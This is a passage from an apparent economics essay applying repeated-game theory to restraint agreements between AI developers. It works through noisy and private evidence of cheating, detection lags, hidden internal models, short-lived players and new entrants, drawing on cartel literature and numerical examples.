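| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | does not deter cheating |
| 2 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 2.46 |
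| 10 | 2.26 |
| For ever | 2.05 |

When evidence is noisy, the best punishment is the shortest one that still deters. The earlier calculations gave less reason for leniency because they assumed perfect evidence, so nobody ever carried out the threat and its severity did no harm.

### Continuation values and the limit of patience

Testing punishments one by one cannot show whether an untested scheme would do better. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a general method that splits a repeated game into the present round and a continuation value, the average payoff a player can expect from the next round onwards. The continuation value may depend on the signal, and players take this into account when choosing their current actions. A promised continuation value is credible only if it is itself the payoff of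 some equilibrium.

This leads to a test they call self-generation. A set of payoffs passes if players can support every payoff in it with choices today and continuation values from the same set. Every payoff in a set that passes is an equilibrium payoff, which can be established without writing out strategies for an infinite future. Some solutions are "bang-bang", meaning that the continuation values jump between the extremes of the set, so intermediate rewards and penalties are unnecessary. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) had already shown this pattern in Green and Porter's model, where the best symmetric equilibrium uses only two levels of output.

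In the pacing game, let D be the drop in each developer's continuation value after an alarm. Cheating adds 2(1 − δ) to a developer's average payoff and costs it δ(q − f)D, so D must be at least 2(1 − δ)/(δ(q − f)). False alarms impose the same drop on honest developers with probability f. With the smallest D that works, the average payoff from pacing is

3 − 2f/(q − f).

At q = 0.8 and f = 0.1 this is 2.71, and two rounds of racing come very close to it. The formula does not include the discount factor because two effects cancel. More patient developers need a smaller punishment relative to the future, but they also give more weight to future false alarms. Once developers are patient enough for restraint to hold at all, further patience does not reduce the loss from a given alarm.

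Better evidence reduces this loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of q to f, so an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake is valuable even if it misses most cheating. If developers demand stronger proof, so that q drops to 0.4 and f to 0.01, the best average payoff rises to 2.95. However, the threshold for δ under the grim trigger also rises, from 0.625 to 0.72, because a cheater is now more likely to escape detection in any one round. Patient rivals should therefore insist on strong evidence, while impatient ones may have to act on weak evidence and accept more mistakes.

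### Evidence of who cheated

The loss in these sums occurs because one alarm has to deter both developers. Both must suffer when it goes off, or one of them would have no reason to pace. If the alarm instead indicates which developer is suspected, the other can be compensated at the suspect's expense.

Suppose each developer has its own alarm, with the same detection rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1. If only one alarm goes off, that developer paces for two rounds while the other races. If both go off, neither is punished. Assume also that everyone can see whether the accused developer really paces. During those two rounds the pair earns a total of 5 a round, compared with 6 when both pace and 2 when both race. At δ = 0.9 the average payoff is 2.88, compared with 2.71 when a single alarm triggers two rounds of joint racing, even though false accusations are almost twice as frequent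 with two alarms.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved the general result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs despite the noise, if no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by another. The evidence can be inconclusive about who cheated, as long as cheating by different players shifts the probabilities of the signals in different ways. When two players have two choices each, the standard form of this condition requires at least three possible signals, so a single on-or-off alarm cannot meet it.

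Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* how a cartel of firms producing lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by watching a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American producer ADM, which was overproducing, but they could not prove it from the price. The cartel then collected each firm's output figures every month, and any firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. These purchases compensated the other firms and punished the overproducer without a price war.

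For AI developers, the difference is between signals about the whole field and signals about one company. A jump in total demand for AI chips may suggest that a company has started to race, but if it doesn't show which one, the only available response is for everyone to race.

### When reacting faster does not help

In the previous section, shorter rounds always made restraint easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that this depends on perfect monitoring. The paper separated three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter wait for reports. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy monitoring, their effects differ because a shorter round or an earlier report also provides less evidence.

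The effect of shorter rounds depends on the kind of news developers receive. One kind is bad news, such as a leak that suggests secret racing. Suppose leaks occur on average once every two years when both developers pace, because some leaks are mistaken, and four times a year when one races. In a very short round, a leak is unlikely in either case, but it remains eight times as likely when one developer races. The best average payoff therefore settles at about 2.71 as rounds shrink, and reacting quickly does no harm.

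Now suppose the only evidence is good news, such as a report confirming that a laboratory has done its safety tests. On average, four reports a year arrive when both pace, and 0.4 a year when one races. A round with no report raises the alarm. If developers review the evidence once a year, silence occurs by chance in 2% of honest years and in 67% of years with cheating, and the best average payoff is 2.94. If they review it every quarter, silence occurs in 37% of honest quarters and the best average payoff drops to 1.63. If they review it monthly, silence occurs in 72% of honest months, so rivals who treat each silent month as suspicious will race almost all the time, and no degree of patience makes restraint possible.

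Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied evidence that arrives continuously, such as a fluctuating market price. In their model, two firms choose how much of an identical product to make, and the price depends on total output plus noise. As the time between chances to change output shrinks to zero, the firms' highest possible profits fall to the level of ordinary competition. In a numerical example with a 10% yearly interest rate, firms that can change output 100 times a year earn at most 1.5% more than under competition, whereas successful collusion would earn them 12.5% more.

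Collusion fails when rounds are very short because false alarms set off too many price wars. Halving a short round halves what a cheater can gain in it, so the test for cheating needs only half the deterrent power. But a price averaged over half the time is noisier evidence, and the chance of a false alarm per round falls by less than half. The number of price wars per year therefore grows as rounds get shorter, until they cancel the whole benefit of colluding. Payments between the firms do not help, because the firms cannot tell from the price which of them overproduced.

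Reviewing the evidence only once a year does not help firms that could act sooner, because each firm still sees the price in the meantime. A firm that has seen high prices for most of the year knows that the review will probably go well, and overproduces in the remaining months. One that has seen low prices cuts back to avoid a price war, and since its rival would cut back too, each expects to bear only part of the cost of having overproduced earlier. Developers who judged one another on a yearly record would face the same problem, since a laboratory with a good record by September could race until December and probably still pass the review.

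Delay helps if it also keeps the evidence from the players. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that collusion becomes possible again if an outside body releases separate figures at fixed intervals, or if all news arrives with a delay, because players cannot adjust to evidence they have not seen. But if each firm could secretly choose how quickly to react, all would react as fast as possible and the collusion would collapse. An independent body that gathered evidence on developers' conduct and reported it at set dates would have to keep its interim findings private to provide this benefit.

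Speed and continuous noise do not rule out cooperation by themselves. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved a folk theorem for games in which players act continuously and see a public signal with continuous noise. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model fail to cooperate because they can react quickly and the price reflects only their total output.

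### Waiting for evidence to arrive

The lag formula assumed that both developers knew exactly how late the news would be. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), covers lags that vary at random and that each player observes privately. Its simplest theorem assumes only that no signal takes more than K rounds to arrive. The players then divide the game into K + 1 "threads". If rounds last a month and news takes at most twelve months, one thread consists of months 1, 14, 27 and so on. A player's action in month 14 depends only on earlier months in the same thread, and everyone has seen the signals from those months by then.

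Each thread works like the original game without a lag, except that its discount factor is δ^(K+1). At r = 0.6, the monthly discount factor is 0.951. If news can take up to twelve months, each thread's discount factor is the thirteenth power of this, 0.52, which is just above the threshold of 0.5. If news could take thirteen months, it would be 0.497 and restraint would fail, which agrees with the limit of 13.9 months in the table above. The theorem puts no restriction on the signals, so the same construction works for noisy evidence, provided each thread's discount factor meets the higher threshold that noise requires.

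Some evidence can arrive arbitrarily late, and some never arrives. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the folk theorem still holds with two players and almost perfect signals if the chance of a signal never arriving is small. The players respond only once both have very probably seen the relevant evidence. For noisy public signals and any number of players, Fudenberg and colleagues let players exchange messages at the end of each round and assume that a player still waiting for a signal thinks it likely that somebody else has already received it. A player who falsely claimed to have seen nothing, or lied about what it saw, would then risk contradicting another player's report, and contradictory reports trigger a return to the stage-game equilibrium.

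These results apply to players patient enough to wait. At a given level of patience, rivals may not have the months that slow evidence takes to arrive. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players, but it also gives an example in which the delays shrink the set of equilibria over a range of discount factors.

Patience and the quality of evidence can partly substitute for each other. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a bound on how strong players' incentives can be, given their discounting, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium. In the example with leaks, if leaks occur at a yearly rate of a when both developers pace and b when one races, and developers can respond at once, restraint requires b − 2a ≥ r. With one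 false leak every two years (a = 0.5), racing has to produce at least 1.6 leaks a year at r = 0.6, and at least 2.1 at r = 1.1. Developers who expect the contest to end sooner therefore need more evidence per year to restrain one another.

The number of rivals also matters. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study large groups in which the noise in the evidence about each player is independent. They measure monitoring by channel capacity, the most information that the signals can carry about the players' actions. Cooperation is impossible when capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. If more developers join the contest while the total information stays the same, each developer's conduct becomes harder to monitor, and restraint may fail even if none of them has become less patient.

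## Private information and unreleased models

The firms in Green and Porter's model can start and end a price war together because they all see the same market price. AI developers seldom share such a signal. One company might hear from a chip supplier that a rival has doubled its order, while the rival hears from a former employee that the first company has cancelled a safety review. Neither would know what the other had heard. Economists call this private monitoring. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that these games are mathematically difficult because the players lack common information.

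### Two companies with different leaks

Suppose companies A and B play the pacing game at δ = 0.9. After each round, each company gets one tip about whether the other raced. Each tip has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. Both companies play the grim trigger and treat a tip that the other raced as a breach.

After the first round, A gets a bad tip. B's strategy called for pacing in that round, so if A believes B is following it, A must conclude that the tip is false. There is a 95% chance that B's own tip about A was good and that B therefore intends to go on pacing. If A carries out its threat, B will soon notice and restraint will collapse. If A ignores the tip, restraint will probably survive. Over the whole game, carrying out the threat is worth 14.0 to A and ignoring the tip is worth 20.7, so A ignores it. But B can work this out too, and can then race without fear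 of punishment.

If the alarm were public, B would see it too and A would expect B to race, so racing would be A's best reply even though both knew the alarm was false. But when tips are private, A doesn't know whether B expects a punishment.

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version of this in 1991, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Topics in Repeated Games*. The proof assumes that the players' signals are independent, that any signal can occur whatever the players do, and that the stage game has a single equilibrium, as the pacing game does. If players never randomise and ignore information that has no bearing on what their rivals will do next, the only equilibrium is to repeat the stage-game equilibrium for ever. This holds however rare errors are, so the grim trigger works when the error rate is zero but fails when it is one in a million. A player that is certain its rival paced will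 treat a tip to the contrary as an error, even if tips are very reliable.

### Strategies that survive private signals

The first way round this result was to make players less certain of each other's strategies. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) found an equilibrium with almost full cooperation for patient players whose signals are rarely wrong. Each player secretly randomises at the start between playing the grim trigger and racing for ever. A bad signal is then evidence that the rival is racing, since it may have been doing so from the outset.

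At δ = 0.52, with tips that are wrong 1% of the time, each company has to race from the start with a probability of about 8%. If A then gets a bad tip after the first round, there is a 90% chance that B really raced, so A does better by racing too. After a long run of good tips, a bad tip probably means either that the tip is wrong or that B got a wrong tip about A a round earlier and is now punishing A. These are about equally likely, so the chance that B is racing is about 50%. That is more than enough for A to race, because A is indifferent between pacing and racing when the chance is 8%. The average payoff is about 2.77 a round, compared with 3 for uninterrupted pacing. At the same δ, the scheme fails if tips are wrong 5% of the time.

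The scheme is harder to use directly when companies are more patient. At δ = 0.9, a company with reliable information prefers the grim trigger unless it is about 94% sure that its rival is racing, so few bad tips would persuade it to punish. Sekiguchi lowers the effective discount factor by splitting the game into threads like those in the previous section. With thirteen monthly threads, a company would respond to a tip about March in April of the following year, and would pace or race in the months between according to other tips. A research programme would probably be very hard to run on this schedule.

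The result is also narrower than a folk theorem. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, notes that it covers only cooperation, leaving out many other feasible payoffs, and that it requires signal errors to shrink and players to become more patient. Obara (1999) extended the same mixture to more than two players.

In 2002, George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied signals that are almost public. Two companies might read the same inspection report, with a small chance that one of them misreads it. Suppose an equilibrium works with fully public signals, and each player strictly prefers its prescribed action. The equilibrium survives such differences if every player is always nearly certain that the others are at the same stage of the plan. Strategies that depend only on the last few signals meet this condition. The grim trigger can fail because a single old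 signal determines everything that follows. A company that has been racing for a year because of one bad report, and has seen only good reports since, may start to suspect that nobody else saw the bad one.

In *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2005) showed that when private signals are rich enough, short-memory strategies are essentially the only ones that keep players coordinated. For developers, this favours a rule such as "race if either of the last two reports was bad" over one that lets old reports affect behaviour indefinitely. However, they cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that, in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, requiring short memory sharply reduces the payoffs that symmetric equilibria can achieve.

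Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2002) instead removed the need for players to guess what others have seen. In a version of their approach that Wolitzky works through, this works because each player keeps its rival exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating. In the pacing game at δ = 0.9, with tips that are wrong 5% of the time, each company starts by pacing. After a bad tip, it switches to racing with 13% probability. Once racing, it switches back after a good tip with 7% probability. The average payoff is 2.89, equal to the best that the previous section's symmetric scheme could achieve with a public alarm of the same quality.

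The plan's weakness is that a company has no positive reason to follow it. When A gets a bad tip, it knows that B was probably pacing, and it is indifferent about what to do next. Wolitzky objects that small random changes in a player's tastes would then determine its choice, rather than an old tip that contains no useful information about the rival. In a company, an investor's phone call could be enough. The probabilities also depend on exact payoffs, and no developer knows its own, let alone its rival's.

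Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski (2006) used related methods to prove a folk theorem for games with almost perfect private monitoring. They grouped rounds into long blocks so that players' beliefs could matter within a block but not at its start. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, dropped the requirement that signals be nearly perfect. The folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games if each player has enough different possible signals, even if the players cannot talk or observe a public coin toss. This removes the theoretical objection that private information makes restraint impossible. But it offers little guidance to two companies holding contradictory leaks, because both must be patient enough for the particular game and follow the same intricate plan without having discussed it.

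### Making an honest report worthwhile

A simpler repair is for both companies to announce their tips publicly after each round, so that both can base their next move on the announcements. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for games in which players see private signals but can communicate publicly. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, let players communicate only through cheap talk, meaning statements that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can verify. Patient players can then sustain payoffs above those in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, provided, roughly, that each choice a player could make produces a distinct statistical pattern in the signals.

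Cheap talk helps only if players tell the truth. If a bad report from A about B leads to two rounds of joint racing, A suffers along with B. Since A also believes the tip is false, it does better to say nothing. If the report instead makes B pace alone for two rounds while A races, A gets 5 a round instead of 3 and has an incentive to invent bad tips.

A has no reason to lie if its own future payoff is the same whatever it reports. In the pacing game, a report that B raced could lead to one round in which B paces alone and one in which both race, with a public coin toss deciding the order. A then gets 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 3, while B gets 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, A's tips are wrong 5% of the time, and both can observe the punishment rounds, B gains 2 by cheating but loses about 3.8 in expected punishment. However, if racing alone were worth slightly more to A than B thought, A would start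 making false accusations.

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna (2016) gave players a stronger reason to be honest. In their model, each firm sees only its own sales, and the firms' sales move together unless one secretly cuts its price. The firms exchange sales figures. If a firm undercuts the others, its sales stop moving with theirs, and because it cannot see their sales, it does not know which false figure would hide the price cut. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, list this model among those in which firms may be unable to collude without communication when their monitoring is poor enough.

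AI developers could compare figures that normally move together, such as growth in paid use. This might expose a company that had broken an agreement on releases, but it would not expose one that was secretly training a stronger model for its own use, since customers would notice nothing.

### A lead that nobody can see

An internal model, which its developer has built and may use but has not released, is harder to deal with than a wrong or missing tip because its effects accumulate. A tip concerns only what a rival did in one round, and another tip comes in the next round. The developer of an internal model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, then release the result all at once. A rival that learns about the programme only on release day has to respond to months of progress in one step.

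Suppose a company races in secret while appearing to pace, and earns the ordinary 3 a year until its rival finds out. If its lead is worth more than 2 a year by then, the company gains by cheating, however patient it is, as with the lasting leads in the previous section. Unlike those leads, this one grows for as long as the secret lasts.

If each month of secret work adds 0.1 a year to the value of the lead, cheating is worthwhile once it has stayed secret for more than 20 months. If each month's gain is 10% larger than the last, because the internal model speeds up the research, cheating is worthwhile after 12 months. This calculation assumes that the lead is permanent and that the cheater can hide the whole programme. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also find that a longer lag before deployment makes mutual pacing harder to sustain.

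Restraint also normally produces unreleased models, because a company that delays a release for further testing keeps the model internal during the delay. From outside, this company looks the same as one holding back a model to build a lead. An agreement that only slows releases therefore leaves honest companies with more unreleased models and makes a dishonest one harder to identify.

If a rival has released nothing, that is evidence about what it has developed. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms in a race where each firm's invention improves in random steps that only that firm sees. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the first to do so has the advantage. Until then, each firm learns only that its rival has not yet patented.

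A rival that stays silent has not yet got far enough to want to patent, but it has also had more time to make progress. In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate, the second effect is stronger, so as the silence continues, each firm grows more afraid that the other is about to patent and becomes willing to patent less valuable inventions itself. If the model applies to AI, a long quiet period could push a developer to release a less finished system, even if its rival had made no progress.

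Yet openness makes matters worse in this model. If both firms can see each other's progress, each knows when the other is close to patenting and tries to move first, so the race ends sooner on average than it does under secrecy. The firms would wait even longer than under secrecy if they could act as a team and each firm's payoff depended only on its own progress. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, similarly found that private information tends to soften competition when a firm does not know whether it has a rival.

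These results apply only partly to AI. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a patent ends the race, whereas AI developers keep competing after a release. Firms in the model choose when to disclose but cannot choose to slow their research, and rushing never causes a disaster. The model is therefore more relevant to when companies release AI systems than to how fast they develop them. It suggests that publishing capability scores for unreleased systems could lead companies to release them earlier, unless the companies could also punish early release.

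### When less information helps

Sugaya and Wolitzky found a case in which secrecy helps firms keep cooperating. Several firms each have a home market, where demand rises and falls, and they agree to stay out of one another's. More information about rivals can make cheating easier to detect, help the firms set the right prices, and help a firm choose the best time to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that a firm always notices when another enters its home market and can set its own price without knowing conditions elsewhere. This leaves only the third effect, so the more precisely firms observe one another, the more patient they must be to sustain the agreement.

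A variation on the pacing game shows why. Suppose a lone racer gets 6 in rounds when its rival is vulnerable, perhaps because the rival's next model is late, and 4 in other rounds, and the two kinds of round are equally likely. A company that cannot tell them apart expects 5 from racing alone, so the grim trigger works at δ = 0.5, as in the original game. A company that can tell them apart can wait to race until its rival is vulnerable, which raises its gain over restraint from 2 to 3. Sustaining restraint then requires a δ of at least 0.6, even though every breach is still detected after one round.

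Secrecy can help only because the information is private. If all signals were public and players acted only on them, better information could not hurt, because players could agree to ignore some of it. But nobody can make a company ignore what it has privately learned about a rival.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a real use of this principle in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026). When a bidding ring feared cheating, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose, so a cheater did not know how low to bid to win. Their calibration suggests that randomising the winning bid may have raised the firms' profits by about 56%.

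The result depends heavily on cheating being easy to see. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the level of transparency affects both how likely a cheater is to be caught and how much it knows about its target. Cooperation requires the same patience under full transparency as under none, and less at any level in between. They also show that secrecy can help cooperation when demand and costs never change, but their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. In other work, they give conditions under which full transparency is best, and these include the case of firms that choose output and face linear demand.

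For AI, this argument for secrecy is strongest when an agreement covers something companies cannot hide, and public releases are the clearest case. If rivals agree to delay releases, everyone will notice a breach, and details of a competitor's schedule or test scores would mainly show a cheater when to break the agreement. The argument is weaker for agreements on the speed of internal development, where the main difficulty is detecting a breach. A company that kept its training runs secret would be hiding the conduct that the others needed to check.

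An outside evaluator could in principle separate information about whether developers are pacing from information about their capabilities. Wolitzky sets out a result that any equilibrium outcome players could reach with their own signals could also be reached if a mediator received all the signals and privately told each player only what to do next. An evaluator inside several laboratories might therefore confirm that each was pacing without revealing its capability scores. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary that knows market demand and discloses it selectively to maximise the firms' joint profit. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, and the intermediary's best policy is to hide how high demand is once it passes a certain level. The equivalent for AI would be to withhold news of a breakthrough that made breaking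 away especially attractive.

The companies would have to trust the evaluator with full access to their work and trust it to disclose little of what it learned. They would also need to have no good sources of their own, because a company with an informant inside a rival's lab would still know when it was advantageous to abandon restraint.

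## New entrants and short-lived players

Every arrangement described so far depends on developers expecting to still be in business when punishment for breaking it would come. A startup may run out of money before then, and a company that does not yet exist is not part of any understanding.

### Players with little future to lose

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied how the folk theorem changes when some players stay forever and others play one round and leave. All players know what happened in earlier rounds, but short-lived players care only about the current one, so in equilibrium each makes its best immediate reply to what it expects the others to do. Patient players can still sustain many outcomes, but only those in which every short-lived player is making such a reply.

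A long-lived and a short-lived developer cannot sustain restraint in the pacing game. The short-lived developer races in every round because it cannot be punished later, so its rival races too, however patient that rival is. In the stag hunt of the first section, a short-lived developer will pace if it is confident that its rival will, because its own fear of disaster is enough to restrain it without the threat of punishment.

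Restraint can also be easier to sustain when the short-lived developer moves first in each round and the long-lived one sees its choice before replying. If the newcomer races, the long-lived developer races in reply and the newcomer gets 1. If it paces, it gets 3, so it paces. The long-lived developer could get 5 by racing after the newcomer has paced, but later newcomers would then race from the start, and at a δ of 0.5 or more this loss is at least as large as the gain. A company that must raise money in a year can therefore be punished for racing if its rivals can detect a breach and respond in a few weeks.

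Short-lived players also weaken the punishments available against long-lived ones, because they will not punish when doing so lowers their own immediate payoff. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a long-lived opponent could hold a player's payoff to −2 a round, but short-lived opponents can hold it only to 0. Similarly, one-time customers are unlikely to boycott a developer that has broken its word if its product is the best one available.

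One-time customers also limit what a developer can gain by choosing at random. Suppose a developer earns 4 in a round if it skips a costly safeguard and 2 if it uses it, and each customer buys only if the safeguard is at least as likely as not. If customers could verify that the developer decides by a fair coin toss, it would average 3. If they see only what it did, it will be tempted to skip the safeguard every time and attribute the choice to the coin. To remove the temptation, skipping has to lead to worse payoffs later, and these penalties reduce the developer's best average to 2, however patient it is. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a general method for calculating such limits, including when the evidence about conduct is noisy.

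### Who might be short-lived

Few AI developers play only one round, but several kinds come close. One is a startup that will fail unless it can show investors a strong model before its next funding round. Suppose that pacing raises the yearly rate at which such a startup fails by 0.4, which means about a one-in-three chance of failing within a year. At r = 0.6, detection must then come within 4.5 months to deter the startup from racing, compared with 13.9 months without the added risk. If pacing adds 1.2 to the failure rate, even instant detection does not deter it, because pacing is then worth no more than mutual racing.

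A laboratory about to be overtaken is in a similar position. In the model of *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (1999), collusion is hard to sustain when one firm has fallen behind or a weak entrant has arrived, because such a firm is likely to leave the market after cheating. Wiseman points out that a rival about to exit also cannot reward or punish anyone else.

The last kind of short-lived player is a leader rather than an organisation. A chief executive who expects to be replaced next year, or a government near the end of its term, may gain from racing now and leave the consequences to a successor.

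Models of overlapping generations partly address this problem. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that an organisation that lasts indefinitely can induce its members to cooperate even though each serves for a limited time. It can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, which suggests that people put in effort early because they expect to benefit later, when others do the same.

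The idea can also apply to two rival companies. Suppose each leader serves four rounds and the two companies change leaders two rounds apart. Both companies pace, except that a leader may race in their final round while the other company keeps pacing. Any other racing leads both companies to race permanently. A leader who follows this arrangement gets 3, 0, 3 and 5, for a total of 11. One who races in the first round gets 5 and then 1 in each of the remaining three rounds, for a total of 8. If leaders value all the rounds of their term equally, following the arrangement is also better in every later round.

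Restraint survives even though every leader has a known last round, but in half of the rounds some company is racing. With ten-round terms, this falls to one round in five. Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* that any mutually beneficial outcome can be approximately sustained if lives and overlaps are long enough. Punishers can be rewarded after the cheater has left, which removes the usual difficulty of rewarding them without also rewarding the cheater.

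This relies on new leaders inheriting both the record and the aims of their predecessors. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, studied rival organisations whose new members have the same preferences as those they replace but did not witness earlier events. A company can pass on its records, and it can give leaders a reason to care about the long term by granting shares that vest years later. Governments are a harder case because an election may bring in a successor with different aims, and then a promise of future restraint means little to the other side.

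### How numbers matter

The standard result on group size comes from price cartels. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive it for n firms that sell an identical product. While they collude, each firm gets 1/n of the total profit π per round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole of π once, and a price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. Colluding is at least as good when (π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, so

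δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

More firms make cheating more attractive because there are more rivals to take customers from, and they make punishment milder because each firm's share of the lost profit is smaller. Replacing δ with e^(−rL), as in the lag formula, gives the longest detection lag such a cartel could tolerate:

| Firms | Lowest δ | Longest lag at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 13.9 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 8.1 months |
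| 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.1 months |

Ivaldi and colleagues add that a larger group should find it harder to agree on terms without talking, though they note that economists have written little about this.

A race between AI developers need not follow the formula, which assumes that the firms divide a fixed profit. If each developer's payoffs stayed at 5, 3 and 1 however many developers there were, the threshold would be 0.5 for both two and ten developers. If instead the developers shared a total of 6 when all paced and 2 when all raced, and a lone racer still got 5, the threshold would be 0.83 for five developers and 0.92 for ten, slightly above the cartel's. Revenue is more like the second case and safety more like the first, since avoiding a catastrophe is worth as much to each of ten developers as to each of two. The more developers care about safety relative to market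 share, the less their number should affect the threshold in this way.

When firms can go bankrupt, the number of competitors can have an irregular effect on collusion. In Wiseman's model, where firms can drive one another out of the market, collusion may be possible with n firms but impossible with either n − 1 or n + 1.

Whatever the payoffs, all the developers will show restraint only if each is patient enough. If each has a 90% chance of being patient enough, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is 81% for two developers, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The rest can still sustain restraint alongside one short-lived developer if it is so far behind that they do better by pacing than by racing too. A short-lived developer near the frontier would probably prevent this.

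This gives some reason to prefer a smaller field, though it helps only while the field stays small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but the firms in their model cannot punish one another. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

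### What the prospect of entry does to patience

Suppose an entrant arrives at random, at a rate of μ a year, and its arrival ends all restraint, so that everyone races and gets P = 1 a year from then on. Honest developers and cheaters get the same amount after entry, so the comparison between them depends on how much each earns above 1 before it.

A developer that keeps pacing earns 2 a year above that level until the entrant arrives or the contest ends. Since the discount rate and the ending rate are both already in r, this stream is worth 2/(r + μ). One that races in secret earns 4 a year above the level until its rivals find out after L years, or until the entrant arrives if that is sooner, which is worth

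4(1 − e^(−(r+μ)L))/(r + μ).

Pacing is at least as good when e^(−(r+μ)L) ≥ 0.5, so the longest tolerable lag is (ln 2)/(r + μ). This is the earlier formula with μ added to r. At r = 0.6 and μ = 0.5, the limit drops from 13.9 months to 7.6. An average wait of two years for an entrant lowers the limit as much as cutting the expected length of the contest from two years to one.

The calculation assumes that entry also ends a secret racer's advantage. If the racer could keep earning 5 after entry until its rivals discovered it, the limit would be 6.4 months.

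Ivaldi and colleagues examine a milder kind of entry, in which an outsider may appear in any round, force prices down to cost and then leave. For two firms the threshold is 1/(2 − μ), where μ is now the probability of entry in each round. At a 25% chance of entry it is 0.57, compared with 0.67 if the entrant ended collusion for good. In both cases, the risk of entry does not change the gain from cheating today, but it lowers the future profits a firm can expect to lose by cheating.

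### Why restraint attracts entrants

A cartel's high price draws in new firms. Restraint between AI developers has a similar effect, because a slow-moving frontier is easier to reach. Copying also tends to be cheaper than leading, since a follower can learn from published methods and products already on sale, and knows which goals are achievable.

Suppose an entrant is two years of full-speed frontier progress behind the leaders and, by copying, makes one and a half years of that progress each calendar year. It catches up in four years if the leaders race, and sooner if they slow down. The table treats the average catch-up time as the average wait for a random arrival and uses r = 0.6.

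| Leaders' speed | Average time to catch up | μ | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 0.375 | 8.5 months |
| Half | 24 months | 0.5 | 7.6 months |
| Complete pause | 16 months | 0.75 | 6.2 months |

The more the leaders slow down, the faster they must detect cheating by one another. The randomness of the entrant's arrival also matters, because if the leaders knew the date, they would know which round of restraint was the last.

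Copying can also hold an entrant back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that depends on these lessons learns less when the leaders pause, so it may slow down too. The table is therefore too pessimistic about entrants that mainly imitate, and more accurate for those with their own ideas and computing power.

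An expected entrant can even give the leaders a reason to cheat. Vasconcelos (2008) showed that breaking a cartel early may be profitable because the price war that follows makes the market less attractive and delays entry. In AI, racing would have a similar benefit by moving the frontier further out of the newcomer's reach. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (*How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, 2014) found that the incentive to break a cartel early disappears if firms use the harshest credible punishment, because it takes away everything the cheater gained from the delay.

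### Admitting, deterring or outrunning an entrant

The simplest response is to admit the newcomer on equal terms. In Correia-da-Silva and colleagues' model, two incumbents choose how much to produce in a growing market that a third firm can enter. After it enters, the firms need more patience to sustain collusion. If the newcomer gets an equal share, the incumbents may prefer never to collude, because two competing firms each earn a ninth of the market's maximum value while three colluding firms each earn a twelfth, and competition also delays entry. Giving the entrant a small share that grows over time is better for the incumbents, but it makes the entrant the firm most likely to cheat, especially just after it enters. A laboratory that joined an AI slowdown from behind would have the same reason to cheat if the terms kept it behind.

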